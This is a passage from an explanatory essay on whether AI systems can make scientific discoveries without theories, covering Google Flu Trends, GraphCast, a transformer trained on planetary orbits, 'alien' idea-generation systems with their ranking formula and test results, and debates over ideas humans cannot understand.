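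That same year, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which seemed to support Anderson. It used people's searches to estimate how many of them had flu. To build it, engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points about visits to doctors. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues reported that the service had at one point predicted more than twice the actual share of visits for flu-like illness. They also noted that the engineers had removed terms about high-school basketball, which Americans play in the flu season. Those terms correlated strongly with flu, so the engineers could reject them only because they had a theory of what causes it.

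Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo raised a mathematical objection in 2017, showing that any large enough dataset must contain regular patterns, even if the data are random. For example, among any six guests at a party, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. More data therefore guarantee more meaningless patterns. And even a real correlation, like the one in the greenhouse records, may not show what would happen if somebody intervened.

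Anderson was right that a system can predict well without an explicit theory. DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts the weather without solving the equations of fluid motion, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) says that systems like it often beat conventional methods that solve those equations. But GraphCast learned from weather records in which a physics-based model had filled the gaps between measurements, so its training data already contained a great deal of theory.

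### Do machines find human concepts?

A system that learns only to predict might arrive at the concepts people use. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues investigated this by training a network to predict the next frames in videos of moving objects, then estimating the smallest number of variables needed for those predictions. For a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another, the estimate was about 4.7. Physicists use four, the angle and speed of each arm. For a video of flames, where nobody knows the right number, the estimate was about 24.

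The researchers then made the network describe the double pendulum with four variables. Two of these roughly matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers couldn't identify the other two. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

This is weaker evidence of alien concepts than it sounds. Suppose one learner describes a pendulum by its angle *a* and speed *b*, in suitable units, and another uses *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Anyone who knows one pair can calculate the other, so both descriptions predict equally well. A network that gets no reward for using the pair people find natural will usually end up with a different one.

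In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well would also find the underlying law. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* explains that they trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict planetary orbits, and then looked for signs of Newtonian mechanics. The model's predictions of the planets' positions were excellent. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that already represents gravity as Newton did, but it predicted the forces badly. When they searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a different one for each sample of solar systems, each complicated and unlike Newton's law.

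An astronomer can predict where a planet will be by fitting an ellipse to its past positions, without any notion of force, so the training didn't require Newton's law. Unlike Newton's law, though, ellipses don't help with tides or falling apples. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares such models to epicycles, the circles moving on circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the positions of the planets.

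### From laws back to patterns

Shalyt and colleagues argue that the most prominent uses of AI in physics have repeated the history of the subject backwards. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles. Kepler then found formulas that fitted the planets, and Newton found principles from which the formulas followed. Early discovery programs began with formulas. BACON, for example, rediscovered Kepler's third law by multiplying and dividing measurements until it found a combination that stayed constant. Jupiter takes 11.86 years to orbit the Sun and is 5.2 times as far from it as the Earth is. The square of 11.86 and the cube of 5.2 are both about 141, so their ratio is about 1, as it is for every other planet. More recent successes such as AlphaFold and GraphCast predict without giving a formula.

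The evidence for this trend is a selection of famous examples, and Shalyt and colleagues call their history approximate. Their list of discoveries includes recent exceptions, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter. They also attribute the trend to what people have chosen to build, so the trend doesn't show that machines naturally tend to find patterns rather than laws.

They make a stronger point about failed predictions. Physicists could ask which assumption to change when Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. If a black-box forecaster misses a storm, its developers can only retrain it, because none of its millions of parameters corresponds to a claim they could give up. This is a disadvantage if a simpler theory exists, but Shalyt and colleagues accept that sometimes none does. Physics often has simple laws because effects at one scale hardly depend on the details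 of another, which isn't the case in parts of chemistry and biology. It's an open question whether protein folding follows a compact law that nobody has found.

In their view, no AI has yet made a discovery in physics by introducing a new principle or mathematical framework. They think the difficulty is judging which ideas are worth years of work, not a lack of creativity, because a large search can produce any number of new ideas. They suggest giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, or a test like the one Hassabis proposed, to learn whether the machines fall short or the remaining laws of physics are just very hard to find.

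### Ideas nobody was about to have

Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, proposed "alien" AI that deliberately looks for hypotheses human scientists are unlikely to reach by themselves. The approach generalises Don Swanson's discovery about fish oil. A program looks for pairs, such as a material and a useful property, that the literature suggests are connected but that no community of researchers is in a position to connect. Since most bad ideas are also ones nobody is working on, *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022) combines a measure of how unlikely scientists are to think of an idea with a measure of its plausibility.

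Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, applied a similar method to research on language models. They reduced 16,068 papers to 273 recurring ideas, which gives about 3.4 million possible combinations of three. One model, trained on which ideas appear together in papers, scores how coherent a combination is. Another, trained on what each author has published, scores how available it is to existing researchers. After putting both scores on a common scale, the program ranks each combination by

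(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability.

Suppose one combination scores 2 for coherence and −1 for unavailability, and another scores 0.5 and 2. With β = 0, the first ranks higher, with a combined score of 2 against 0.5. With β = 0.7, the value the researchers used to generate ideas, the second ranks higher, with 1.55 against −0.1.

To test the rankings, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025, took the 10,000 highest-ranked of its 1.1 million combinations, and counted how many appeared in papers published in 2025. A combination is "new" if its three ideas had never appeared together in an earlier paper.

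| β | Combinations found in 2025 papers | Compared with chance | New combinations found | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.4 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.2 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate preference for unavailable ideas helped the system find new ones, but with the preference set at 0.6, the system did barely better than chance. Its other choices may still have been good, because an idea that nobody was about to have won't appear in next year's papers. The test therefore can't confirm the ideas that matter most to the project, and Artiles and colleagues say that the best evidence would take years to collect.

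They also had ten people with postgraduate training rate ten ideas from each method. The alien ideas and those that Claude Opus 4.7 chose from the same list both averaged 4.03. Random combinations averaged 3.75, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.68, which suggests that such a small study can't separate good ideas from mediocre ones very well. The alien ideas' clearest advantage was variety. On a measure of how many distinct ideas a collection contains, 300 alien ideas counted as about 225, while 300 that Claude chose in separate chats counted as about 57. When Claude chose all 300 in one chat, the figure rose to 198.

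The system can only recombine ideas that people have already published, so its list would never include a new concept like the curved spacetime of general relativity.

### Ideas people could not follow

In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) call a system that produces such unexpected but understandable ideas a "cultural alien". A "cognitive alien" would produce ideas that no human could understand, such as a prediction that depends on associations in a thousand dimensions.

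People have often come to understand strange results from machines. Shalyt and colleagues mention a counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable found to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when formulas built from polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample looked opaque at first, but mathematicians later explained it geometrically and generalised it. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game without human games, and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

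Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that language models may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their argument is mathematical. An idealised model has more possible internal properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties must lack a description. But a real model is a finite file of numbers that itself describes everything the model does, so the important question is whether there is a description short enough for a person to grasp. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models contain distinctions that people can't express.

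Sceptics doubt that such ideas could amount to science. Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, defines science as the art of explaining nature to humans and concludes that "there is no science beyond our language". His program OLIVAW taught itself the board game Othello well enough to play a former world champion, but he doesn't regard it as a scientist because it couldn't tell anyone what it had learned. His conclusion follows from his definition of science, much as some definitions of intelligence settle whether it requires experiments. Whether or not OLIVAW counts as a scientist, it could use what it had learned to win games.

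David Deutsch's objection doesn't depend on a definition. He holds that people can understand anything that can be understood, because they can invent new concepts and extend their memory with paper and computers. If so, a cognitive alien would only be ahead of us. He may be right in principle, but an explanation that took a thousand years to learn would be of little use to anyone alive today.

The method behind a discovery can be unfamiliar when the idea isn't, and vice versa. No person would have found FunSearch's 512 cards by scoring a million programs, but anyone can lay them out and confirm that they contain no set. The distinctions that Pierucci and colleagues are looking for might be beyond human understanding, but their plan for studying them is an ordinary experiment. Researchers would find a pattern of activity inside a model, change it, and observe how the model's behaviour changed.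 They could do this without ever learning what the pattern means.
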